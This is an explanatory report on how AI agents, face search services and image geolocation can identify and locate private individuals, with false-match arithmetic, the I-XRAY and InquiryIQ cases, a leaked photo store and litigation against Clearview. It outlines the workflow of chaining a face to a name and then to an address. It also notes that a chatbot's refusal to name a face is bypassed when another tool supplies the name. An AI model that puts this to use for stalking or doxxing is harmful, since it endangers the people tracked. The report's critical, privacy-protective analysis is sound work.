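# AI agents that find and identify private individuals

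## What it takes to find a person, and what agents change

Most people leave traces of themselves in public. A land register holds an owner's name, a sports club posts a team photograph, and someone posting on a forum under a pseudonym mentions a job and a town. One trace reveals little, but enough of them together can show who a person is and where they live. Investigators, reporters, debt collectors and stalkers have long combined these traces by hand.

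AI agents can now do much of the work of connecting pieces of information about a person. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as web search, over many steps to complete a task. Most of the information it finds was already public, but connecting it used to take a lot of effort. The change matters most to private individuals, meaning people with no public role that would make their whereabouts or personal life a matter of public interest.

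### Three tasks

Finding a person can mean going from a name to a location, from a face to a name, or from a pseudonym to a name.

A searcher who has a name wants a home address, a workplace, and perhaps the hours the person is there. Many people share names, so the typical error is to identify someone else with the same name. Much of the information is on people-search sites, which can be searched by name and show or sell addresses, phone numbers and lists of relatives.

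A searcher who has only a photograph uses face search, a service that takes a picture of a face and returns other images of the same person with their web sources. One of those sources often gives the person's name. Errors occur when the service returns images of a lookalike instead.

Deanonymization, or re-identification, means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account, text or record to a named person. It can identify the wrong person when someone else fits the same description.

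Searchers can chain these tasks, for example by using a face to find a name and then the name to find an address. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the address is right 81% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the searcher still finds a real address, but it belongs to an unrelated person.

Doxxing and stalking come up throughout. Doxxing is publishing someone's identity, address or other personal details without consent, usually to expose them to harassment. Stalking is repeated unwanted following, contact or monitoring that leaves a person afraid, though legal definitions vary. A doxxer needs an audience, but a stalker may want to keep the search secret, especially from the target.

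### Who does the searching

How much an agent adds depends on what the searcher already has. A stranger who has seen someone once, on a train or in a video, starts with almost nothing and has to work out who the person is before finding where they live. A former partner knows the person's name, birth date, relatives and habits, and may lack only the new address. Harassing groups split the work among many people, and because no single member answers for a mistake, they can risk publishing a guess.

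According to the technology news site The Decoder, organisations that might search for people include states that want to unmask dissidents or journalists, companies that want to link forum posts to customer profiles, and criminals who tailor fraud to the victim. States already have analysts, legal powers and data closed to everyone else, so an agent probably helps them least in any single case, though it may let them look at far more people. People who have a motive but no search skills gain the most relative to what they could do before.

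### Practical obscurity

Until now, the effort needed to find a person has protected most people. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that public information has when it is scattered and takes a lot of work to collect. The phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS reporter had asked the FBI for any matters of public record in a businessman's rap sheet, a compiled history of arrests, charges and convictions. The Court let the FBI refuse, citing a "vast difference" between records found through a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place.

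That ruling limits what federal agencies release but does not restrict private compilers. *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) quotes a commentator of the time, Harry Hammitt, who pointed out that a news organisation could send reporters to the same courthouses and lawfully build the same database. *Privacy and Court Records* (Ardia) describes how courts have since moved their files online, which has reduced the effort involved. Effort also mattered in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), where the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, partly because such records let them retrace anyone's movements with almost no work. This ruling also binds the government and not a private person with an agent.

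European law comes closer to protecting obscurity itself. In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated bringing together facts about a person as an intrusion in its own right, because a search on a name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of that person's life that would otherwise be very difficult to piece together. A search engine may therefore have to remove a link from the results for a name even when the page itself remains lawfully online.

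Under EU law, whether data is personal also depends partly on the cost of identifying someone. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes the test in the CJEU's 2016 *Breyer* ruling as whether identification would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and manpower. The rules at issue in the court's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) also count cost, time and available technology as factors. A record that nobody could trace at reasonable cost in 2016 may therefore be personal data today purely because tracing became cheap. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* explains that the same data can also be personal for one holder and not for another. Agents that anyone can rent narrow those differences because they give holders more similar means of identifying people.

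### How an agent searches

An agent works in a loop. It picks the known facts that would narrow the field most, uses them to search, and reads some of the results. It then forms a hypothesis, for example that a particular engineer at a particular firm wrote some posts. Next it looks for evidence that would confirm or refute the hypothesis, preferably evidence it didn't use to form it. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, the agent rules out that candidate and plans a new search. The loop ends when the agent names someone or gives up. Being able to give up is useful because an agent that always names someone will often name the wrong person.

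In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran agents of this kind on forum users. A model first condensed each user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts about their career, interests and demographics. An agent then searched the web for a person who matched the profile, compared sources, and either named a candidate or abstained.

A search engine performs one turn of this loop, and the user does the rest. The user has to think of a query, which is hard with only a vague description. The user also has to read the results and notice, for example, that a graduation year on one page rules out the man described on another.

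A chatbot answering from memory can reason about the description, but it retains very little from training about people who are not famous. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), DeepSeek V3 without web search produced an average of 2.9 facts per person. Human experts found 15.4, taking about 18 minutes per person, and the study's own agent system found more than the experts.

A skilled human could do most of this. Lermen and colleagues note that their agents rely on clues an investigator would also spot, but take minutes instead of hours. It is less clear how much the language model contributes, because the agents depend on commercial search systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and some of the matching may happen there.

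### How many facts it takes

A few ordinary facts are often enough to single someone out, because each one narrows the set of people it could be. A primer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of possible people. A fact true of a share *p* of the population gives −log₂ *p* bits, so a fact true of one person in eight gives three bits. Singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 28.3 bits for the United States, which has about 340 million people.

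The mathematician Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, worked out what three ordinary facts contribute, splitting the date of birth into birthday and age:

| Fact | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.0 |
| Day and month of birth | 8.5 |
| Age | 6.4 |
| ZIP code (US postcode) | 13.8 |
| Total | 29.7 |

The ZIP code figure depends on how the average is taken. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) calculates that a ZIP code of average size, with about 7,500 people, gives 15.4 bits. The average over people is lower, at 13.8 bits, because more people live in populous ZIP codes, which give fewer bits.

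Either way, the total exceeds 28.3 bits, so sex, date of birth and ZIP code together should single out most Americans. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) found that in the 1990 census this combination was probably unique for 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. The share fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

Identifying a person from a unique combination of facts requires a second source that links those facts to a name. Hospital records that US states released for research left out names but often kept the ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars, and it had the same three facts next to each voter's name and address. Anyone with both files could match names to diagnoses. The open web now serves as the second source, and it covers far more kinds of fact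 than a voter list.

The 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation and got 61% for the same 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle was not certain why the figures differed, but suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. The bit counts are also more consistent with the lower figure. A surplus of 1.4 bits (29.7 less 28.3) means that on average 2^−1.4, or 0.38, other people share all three facts. If these matches occur at random, the chance that nobody else shares all three is e^−0.38, about 68%.

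People are much harder to identify when their details are imprecise. Giving only the year of birth instead of the full date removes 8.5 bits of identifying information. Golle found that only 0.2% of Americans were unique on sex, ZIP code and birth year, and that the median person under 50 shared all three with about 200 people.

These sums are approximate because they assume that people are spread evenly and that facts are independent. Sweeney mentions a Chicago ZIP code, mainly a retirement community, with fewer than a dozen residents under 65, so being under 65 nearly identifies someone there. By Golle's count, a 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared her sex, age and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Bits add up only when facts are independent, meaning that one does not help to predict another. In EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.6 bits alone but nothing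 to someone who already knows the birthday. Sex and age also overlap slightly, since women live longer.

The same arithmetic works for facts that no census tabulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forum user lets slip that they live in a city of 200,000 people, work in a trade that one American in 1,000 practises, and have twins, as one person in 50 does. The city gives 10.7 bits, the trade 10.0 and the twins 5.6, for a total of 26.3 bits, and about four people in the country fit. One more remark may identify the user, provided that every fact is right. A searcher who takes a joke literally, or relies on a job the user has since left, will rule out the user and may be left with somebody else.

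Even a good match is not proof of identity. Sweeney used birth date, sex and ZIP code to pick out the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. The match was correct, but *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* estimates that a match on those three facts had a 77% chance of being correct. Adding his number of children would have raised the chance to 99.8%.

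### Precision and recall

A single success rate doesn't show how often a system names the wrong person, so researchers report two measures. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of all the people sought whom the system correctly identifies. For example, if a system is given ten anonymous accounts, names owners for only six, and gets five right, its precision is 5/6, or 83%, and its recall is 5/10, or 50%.

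Lermen and colleagues ran their largest agent test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on almost all the rest. Its precision was therefore 90% (226/251) and its recall 67% (226/338).

A more cautious system usually gains precision but loses recall. The effect of low precision depends on who is searching. A stalker with one target can check a guess by other means, so a system's frequent errors do little to protect the target. When a group publishes its first guess, a wrong one harms a bystander.

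Test figures also depend on how many of the targets can be found. All 338 of those users had a public LinkedIn profile. Suppose a hypothetical system names the right person 60% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time when the target has left enough traces, and names a wrong person 5% of the time when the target has left none. If all targets have left enough traces, its precision is 60/65, or 92%. If only one in ten has and the rest have left none, 1,000 searches produce 60 right names and 50 wrong ones, and precision drops to 55%.

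The number of candidates also matters, because a method's score among a few people does not simply carry over to many. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* offers a way to predict how the method will do at the larger scale.

Most investigative agents have no published figures of this sort. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of systems that investigate from public sources, found no open benchmark in common use. Only one of the systems it covers had a measured rate of fabricated findings, which was 4% under favourable conditions.

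## From a photograph to a name or a place

A face is harder to search for than a name, because changes in light, angle, age and expression can leave two photographs of the same person with few pixels in common. Face search therefore converts each face into a list of numbers that stays similar across photographs of the same person. The background of a photograph can also show where it was taken, and multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, have become good at reading such clues.

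### How face search works

The service builds an index before anyone searches. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, collects images from web pages and records the address of each page. A detector locates every face in each image, and the software crops and rotates the faces so the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. The detector doesn't distinguish a photo's subject from the people behind them. Michigan Public (2023) described searches that turned up people in the background of restaurants or at concerts, in photos they had not known existed.

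Next, a neural network turns each cropped face into a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people and adjust it until pictures of one person produce vectors that lie close together and pictures of different people produce vectors that lie far apart. If every vector has length 1, a common measure of closeness is the dot product:

s(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

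The result is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for unrelated ones.

When a user uploads a photograph, the service computes its vector and looks for the nearest vectors in the index. Checking billions of them one by one would be slow, so large systems usually group similar vectors in advance and search only the most promising groups, which occasionally misses a match. The service then drops every face whose similarity falls below a threshold. A lower threshold finds more pictures of the right person but also more lookalikes.

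Finally, the service returns the matching images with links to the pages they came from. A correct face match can still lead to the wrong name, for instance when a caption on one of those pages lists five people and the searcher picks the wrong one.

Ordinary reverse image search looks for identical or visually similar pictures, whereas facial recognition derives features from the face and compares them with a collection indexed by face (Arntz, 2026, *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*). Reverse image search can find other copies of a holiday photo, but it will usually miss a different photo of the same person taken years later.

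PimEyes, a face search service open to the public, says that it does not use biometric matching, a distinction that may matter to regulators. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update in *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025) that the service compares "photographic indexes" built from general visual features such as shapes, colour profiles and contrast. But the company's homepage, *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, advertises "advanced face recognition technology". Biometric Update also reported that British detectives uploaded the mugshot of a man who had been in hiding for more than 27 years, and the service returned a photo of him at his retirement party in Thailand. That result looks like face recognition, since colour and contrast could hardly have connected the two pictures.

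### Who can search, and how many faces

Anyone can use PimEyes. Users must confirm that they are of legal age and have a legal right to run the search, but Gobronidze concedes that the company has limited control over misuse. The index has grown quickly. An early account, *Face Recognition for the Masses*, put it at more than 900 million faces, and by 2025 Gobronidze put it at 3.5 billion photographic indexes. That year the company was also preparing to add online video search.

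Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition to police forces, other government agencies and the military. It now has more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* gave the figure as 50 billion in 2024 and 40 billion the previous November. The company gathers the images from news sites, public social media pages, mugshot sites and other open sources. Many of the images must show the same people, since 70 billion is several times the number of people alive.

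A stalker cannot simply buy a Clearview account, partly because a 2022 US court settlement restricts the company's dealings with private organisations. But police also use PimEyes, a face search service open to the public. A 2024 Biometric Update headline reported that UK police had used it more than 2,000 times.

Removing a face from such an index is possible but unreliable. PimEyes told Biometric Update that it had handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests in the first part of 2025 and that about 58% had led to a deletion. People are also unlikely to request the removal of a photo they don't know exists.

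### Why large indexes produce false matches

A system makes a false match when it decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. The false-match rate is the share of such comparisons that it gets wrong in this way. The expected number of false matches in one search is

expected false matches = faces searched × false-match rate

At an illustrative false-match rate of one in a million, a search of a billion faces produces about 1,000 false matches. Some real collections are that large. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that US immigration agents use a phone app that draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

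| Collection | Images | False matches at one in a million | False matches at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government databases | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| PimEyes | 3.5 billion | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| Clearview AI | 70 billion | 70,000 | 70 |

The rates in the table are illustrative, not measurements of these systems. They show that a system a thousand times more accurate would still return some strangers. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^−E, where E is the expected number of false matches. When E is 1, that chance is 63%.

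Advertised accuracy figures are little help in judging how reliably a face search identifies someone. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reported that Clearview scored above 99% in a test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That was a one-to-one test, in which the system checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a border gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport. A search, by contrast, compares one face with billions. PimEyes claims "99.5% Search Accuracy" on its homepage but doesn't explain there what the figure measures. It cannot mean that 99.5% of comparisons are right, because 0.5% of 3.5 billion comparisons would be 17.5 million wrong results per search.

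The service shows users only the results most similar to the photo they searched. If the index contains a clear photo of the right person, that photo will usually rank near the top. The risk of misidentification is greatest when the index has no photo of the person, because the top result is then always somebody else. That result may still look convincing, since the service has picked the closest lookalike out of billions. Michigan Public published an example of PimEyes results in which some hits showed unrelated people.

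False matches are also unevenly distributed. One lookalike with 40 photos online can produce 40 false matches, which a careless searcher may count as 40 pieces of evidence. Relatives are more likely than strangers to be falsely matched because they tend to look more alike. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. If the rate for some group is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the expected number of false matches per billion faces rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

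### What an agent's cross-checks can fix

An AI agent can open the source pages and check each candidate against whatever else the searcher knows. Suppose a search returns 1,000 lookalikes, and the searcher knows the person's city, which matches one candidate in 100, and age range, which matches one in five. If those facts are independent of each other and of the person's looks, about 1,000 / (100 × 5), or two, lookalikes remain. Another fact that fits one person in 20 would probably rule out both.

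This works only with facts about the person in the photograph that the searcher had before settling on a candidate. If an agent picks a lookalike, finds a name on the source page, and searches for that name, it may find an employer, a home town, a sister and a running club. These will fit together because they all describe the lookalike. Their agreement shows that the agent has gathered facts about one person, but it is no evidence that this person is in the original photograph.

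More photographs of the candidate don't help much, because a lookalike who resembles the target in one picture will probably resemble them in the next. A scar, a tattoo, or evidence that the candidate was in another country on the day the photograph was taken is much more useful. The background of the photograph can also help, because the location doesn't depend on the person's face.

A finished profile also makes a doubtful face match harder to notice. Search results showing several different faces look uncertain, but a dossier with a name, a job and an address looks settled even when all of it depends on that one match. An agent could reduce this problem by keeping the evidence for the face match separate from what it found afterwards, and by stopping when only the face connects the photograph to the named person.

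### I-XRAY and smart glasses

In October 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses, face search engines and a language model in a project called I-XRAY. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition search engine claims 50k new photos of missing people* describes how the system automatically captured people's faces with the glasses and ran them through the search engines. The language model then picked out names and other details from the pages that came back. According to the article, the system could find a stranger's name, phone number, home address and relatives' names in under two minutes.

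The students built the demonstration to warn about privacy risks. All of its components already existed, but the students connected them so that the wearer no longer had to take a photo, upload it and read the results. The face search engine supplied the pages, so the language model only had to read text and did not need to recognise anyone. A chatbot's refusal to name a face is therefore no safeguard when another tool supplies the name. The reports describe what the system found but not how often it named the wrong person, so they don't show how reliable it was.

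Gobronidze said PimEyes received 53 enquiries about connecting other software to its search engine in the month after the demonstration, compared with seven in the whole previous year, an increase of about 90 times in the monthly rate. It is unclear from the enquiries what the senders wanted to build, and some may have been harmless, but Gobronidze took them as a sign that others had similar ideas. By mid-2025 the company had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its terms, after analysing their search patterns.

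Meta was meanwhile developing its own face recognition. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relayed a WIRED report of 4 June that the companion app for Meta's glasses contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag. The code was inactive, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology. Core components had been in the app since January. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta removed the code the day after WIRED published its findings. The app was on about 50 million phones by then.

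*Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that NameTag, unlike I-XRAY, compared faces with profiles stored on the phone, and that the person in view would have received no notice. A small local store greatly reduces false matches. At the illustrative rate of one in a million, comparing one passer-by with 1,000 stored profiles gives an expected 0.001 false matches. After 10,000 passers-by, or ten million comparisons, the expected total is ten. The system can't name a stranger unless somebody has put that person's profile in the store.

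By late September 2026, Meta had built face recognition for its glasses but had not switched it on, and had removed the code from the app. That decision does not affect other companies' or individuals' software, such as I-XRAY, which needed only a camera that people nearby were unlikely to notice. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne noted that some people were physically disabling it.

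### What InquiryIQ does after a match

Clearview has also experimented with adding an agent to its face search. In September 2026 WIRED revealed a prototype called InquiryIQ, based on parts of the tool's code that Clearview's login page was sending to visitors' browsers before they logged in. *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026), a detailed Russian account of the findings, reports that the files included thousands of lines of interface code, with instructions and warnings. They did not include the code that runs on Clearview's servers, so they show how the company meant the tool to work but not how well it worked.

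An investigator starts with an ordinary Clearview search and selects information from the results. The investigator can add age, sex, race, and hair and eye colour, which, according to the interface, help the AI make more accurate decisions. The agent then searches websites and images, opens pages, and runs face recognition on the photographs it finds. It collects the results in a "Candidate Graph", a map of possible identities and the connections between them. A person's entry can include likely addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts, aliases, arrest records and associates.

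Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and says people would have to verify what it finds, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*. The interface warns that accounts, arrest records and demographic details may be wrong, and officers must confirm that they have independently checked a result before adding it to a profile. The company says no police user has had access to the tool. Clearview had tried models from xAI and others available through Amazon's cloud service, but had not decided whether any was suitable.

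Critics reply that the problem starts before verification. Antipov reports that privacy specialists fear police will be able to investigate far more people once a search takes almost no time or labour, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool. On the social media server of the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, Baker (2026) added that such a tool makes face recognition data much more valuable, and that even having no online profile becomes "suspicious". The published descriptions of InquiryIQ's interface don't show it treating a missing profile as suspicious, but an investigator used to full profiles might.

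Human verification also takes up the time that the tool is supposed to save. If a profile contains 30 items and an officer needs two minutes to check each one properly, the profile takes an hour. An officer with a queue of such profiles has good reason to click the confirmation without checking, and the software may be unable to detect this. Even a careful officer can find every item correct when the original match is wrong, because the tool first matches the photograph to a name and then collects the address, employer and phone number of the person with that name. If that person is a lookalike, face recognition on more photographs of them may reinforce the mistake. The most important check is whether the first photograph shows the named person, and the officer needs evidence from outside the profile to make it.

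Clearview argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion, and this argument deserves more credit. Manual searches often leave little trace, whereas a log of every query, page and model could let a defence lawyer find the point at which the investigation treated two people as one. As Antipov points out, this depends on the system keeping full logs. The defence would also need access to them.

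### Locating a photograph from its background

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even if face search finds nothing. The simplest way is through metadata, since many phones store coordinates in the image file. Large social media platforms usually remove the coordinates from uploaded pictures, but signs, road markings, plants, buildings and the shape of the hills can still indicate the location. Experienced players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street-level photo was taken, have long been able to recognize places from these details by eye.

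Researchers measure the error of a location guess as its distance in kilometres from the true location. They usually report the median error, or the share of guesses within a set distance, such as 1 km for a street or 25 km for a city. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reports that a specialised system trained on GeoGuessr data placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 km. The system also won all six matches against one of the world's best GeoGuessr players.

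General models can work out where a photograph was taken without special training. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Google Street View images from around the world. Many had a median error below 300 km, and giving them extra tools reduced the error by up to 30.6%. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used pictures closer to what people post, including selfies taken in private settings. The 11 models tested on its 500 photographs consistently located them better than non-experts did. These results are all more than a year old, and current models probably do better.

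A median error of 300 km is too large to find a person, though it is impressive for a photograph that could be from anywhere on Earth. A circle with that radius covers about 283,000 square kilometres, which is more than the United Kingdom. At a constant population density, the number of people inside the circle is proportional to the square of the error. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, as in a built-up area, an error of 25 km leaves about two million people and an error of 1 km leaves about 3,100. In the United States, narrowing the search to two million people gives about 7 bits of identifying information, and narrowing it to 3,100 gives almost 17, which is more than a ZIP code provides.

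The median error also doesn't show how far off the bad guesses are. A model that guesses within 5 km slightly more than half the time, and picks the wrong continent otherwise, has a median error below 5 km. For someone searching for a person, it matters more whether the model can flag its bad guesses.

Photographs are hardest for models to place when they show little that is specific to one location. A plain bedroom wall, a chain hotel or a stretch of motorway could be in thousands of places. Suburbs built to the same plan are easy to confuse, and a model trained on few pictures of a region has less to compare a new one with. Street View tests avoid many of these difficulties, because every image shows a public road that a camera car has visited. But they also leave out clues a real searcher may have, such as a caption that names the town or other pictures from the same account that show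 the same street from another angle. An agent can combine such clues and check a guess against maps, so single-image test results may understate what it can do with an entire account.

Even an exact location only shows where the camera was, so a single beach photo is weak evidence of where someone lives. A year of photos from the same balcony is much stronger evidence. A stalker may not need the home address if the pictures show where the person will be every Tuesday.

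### The photographs that searchers upload

Photographs that people upload for a face search can later be exposed online. Reports in August 2026 described an online store of images with no password, which the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found and traced to ClarityCheck, a people-search service that offers to identify the person in an uploaded picture. Information Security Buzz reported that it held 9,042,977 image files, or about 450 gigabytes. Most were in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles", and some showed children.

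The nine million files included cropped and resized copies of the same pictures, according to 9to5Mac, so the file count is not a count of people. The people pictured may never have used ClarityCheck, or even heard of it. The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* points out that the service let users upload someone else's face, and that some of the images seemed to come from social media, dating profiles and screenshots. The collection therefore included photos of people whom someone else had wanted to identify. Being in it could itself endanger a person hiding from an abuser.

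Fowler also found images older than the 14 days for which ClarityCheck's terms say it keeps uploads. WIRED reported a second flaw in the company's website that let people without special access look up possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses for a named person. The Next Web says no report had directly connected those contact details to the exposed photos. Anyone who obtained a photo could still have tried to find the person's name with a face search on another site.

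ClarityCheck disputed that the images were publicly exposed, saying that reaching them required a web address that search engines did not list. That defence is weak, since Fowler found the address in the public code of the company's own website. Information Security Buzz says the company restricted access after Fowler's notice, but Arntz says it did so only when WIRED made contact in July, despite earlier alerts. Fowler found no evidence that anyone had misused the images, but without public access logs he could not tell whether others had downloaded them.

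The person in the photograph cannot guard against this kind of leak. ClarityCheck asks users to confirm that they have the right to upload a picture, but as Arntz observes, a checkbox cannot stop anyone from lying. Agents could make these stores of photographs grow faster, because an agent that sends the same face to several services to cross-check a match leaves a copy with each, and each may keep it longer than its policy allows.

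## Legal action against face-search companies

Face-search companies index people without their consent, and some of those people have gone to court. Regulators, privacy groups and class-action lawyers have pursued the companies since January 2020, when *The New York Times* published an investigation of Clearview AI. Most of the cases concern Clearview. PimEyes has faced far fewer, although a stalker can sign up for PimEyes but not for Clearview.

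Legal disputes over face-search companies have so far mostly been about who has jurisdiction over them. Courts have spent much less time on whether anyone may build a searchable index of strangers' faces.

### Why a face index breaks European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, bars companies from processing biometric data to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview and PimEyes, Vlačihová explains that a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when an algorithm extracts a vector from it. In Vlačihová's view, Clearview meets none of the ten exceptions.

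Clearview collects only pictures that anyone can see without a password. That is a weak defence under the GDPR, because why someone posted a picture still matters. In a decision published in November 2021, the French regulator, the CNIL, found that people who post photographs online do not reasonably expect a company to use them to build a face recognition system for the police.

The GDPR also covers some companies with no office in Europe, including those that monitor the behaviour of people there. These companies must appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview has not appointed one, and Vlačihová notes that this makes it harder for regulators to deliver their decisions.

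### The British fine and the fight over jurisdiction

Between June 2019 and March 2020, a small number of British clients tried Clearview's service and ran 721 searches. By the time the UK's Information Commissioner acted, the company's clients were in the United States and in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama. On 18 May 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 (then €9 million), according to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The Commissioner also ordered the company to delete UK residents' data. Among other breaches, the Commissioner found that Clearview had no lawful basis for its index and had not respected people's rights to see and erase their data.

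Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions. The tribunal first considered whether the Commissioner had any power over the company. That depended on whether UK law applied to a company abroad, and then on whether the law covered this kind of work. The tribunal ruled on this nearly a year after the hearing.

The law applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb. It counted where people are, whom they meet and what they are doing as behaviour, but not their name, height or hair colour. Search results shown to the judges revealed people's homes, relationships, jobs and drinking habits. The tribunal concluded that Clearview's clients monitored people, because they used such details to work out where someone would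 be and arrest them. It found that Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, since sorting faces by their vectors does not reveal what people do. The law still applied to Clearview because its processing was related to its clients' monitoring.

Clearview nevertheless won in October 2023. The tribunal ruled that the company's work fell outside the scope of data protection law because its clients were foreign states engaged in policing and national security. The Commissioner therefore had no jurisdiction, and the tribunal overturned the fine and the deletion order.

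The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025. Its three judges held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept for themselves, and that a private company does not qualify for it by working for a state. They also read "monitoring" more broadly than the lower tribunal had. Automated collection, sorting and storage of data can count as monitoring if somebody may later use the data to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The regulator's own account, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), reports that the ICO won on three of its four grounds.

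A UK tribunal decided that the Commissioner had the power to fine Clearview AI and sent the case back for the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. The headline of Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* therefore slightly overstates the ruling. Clearview called the regulator's appeal "completely unprincipled" and obtained permission in December 2025 to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal.

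That court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three grounds of appeal as Privacy International describes them. The charity supports the Commissioner in the case, so much of what is known about Clearview's argument comes from an opponent.

| Question on appeal | Clearview | Commissioner and Privacy International |
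|---|---|---|
| Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK? | No | Yes |
| Does its processing relate to monitoring by its clients? | No | Yes |
| Does serving foreign states take that processing outside the UK GDPR? | Yes | No, because only states can claim that protection |

To win its appeal, Clearview must show that it does not monitor anyone, because otherwise UK law applies to its own conduct. It must also show either that its work is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that working for foreign states exempts it. The claim that it does not monitor anyone looks hard to sustain, because a client can ask Clearview to report whenever its software finds a new picture of the same person. Even the First-tier Tribunal accepted that using these alerts over time could amount to monitoring.

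In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*, Crane (2026) expects wide interest among data protection lawyers because the Court of Appeal is interpreting the EU's GDPR as well as the UK's. But its ruling will not bind courts in the EU.

Clearview also argued at the hearing that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The claim may have some basis, because Clearview has no easy way to pick out images of British people. Faces don't show nationality, and the company estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images had location coordinates. It could wait for people to come forward, which would leave most of the data in place, or delete far more than the order requires.

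### Fines in the EU

Regulators in four EU countries have fined Clearview, and the company is not known to have paid any of them.

| Country | Date | Fine | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply | None |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | None |

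The fines total more than €100 million, including the British one. Regulators are not known to have seized any Clearview assets in these countries, and the company has no clients, offices or bank accounts there from which they could easily collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so a regulator cannot simply collect in New York. The Greek regulator also ordered Clearview to delete its data and stop processing, but Vlačihová reports that it failed even to serve the decision on the company.

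The smallest of the European cases concerned Clearview's refusal to erase data. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator confirmed that the GDPR applied to the company but did not fine it.

In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors, relying on a provision that makes some data protection breaches a crime. Managers in New York can ignore a fine on the company more easily than the risk of arrest when they travel to Europe. But the complaint is only a request for an investigation, and it is unclear whether prosecutors have opened a case.

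### The Illinois biometric privacy law

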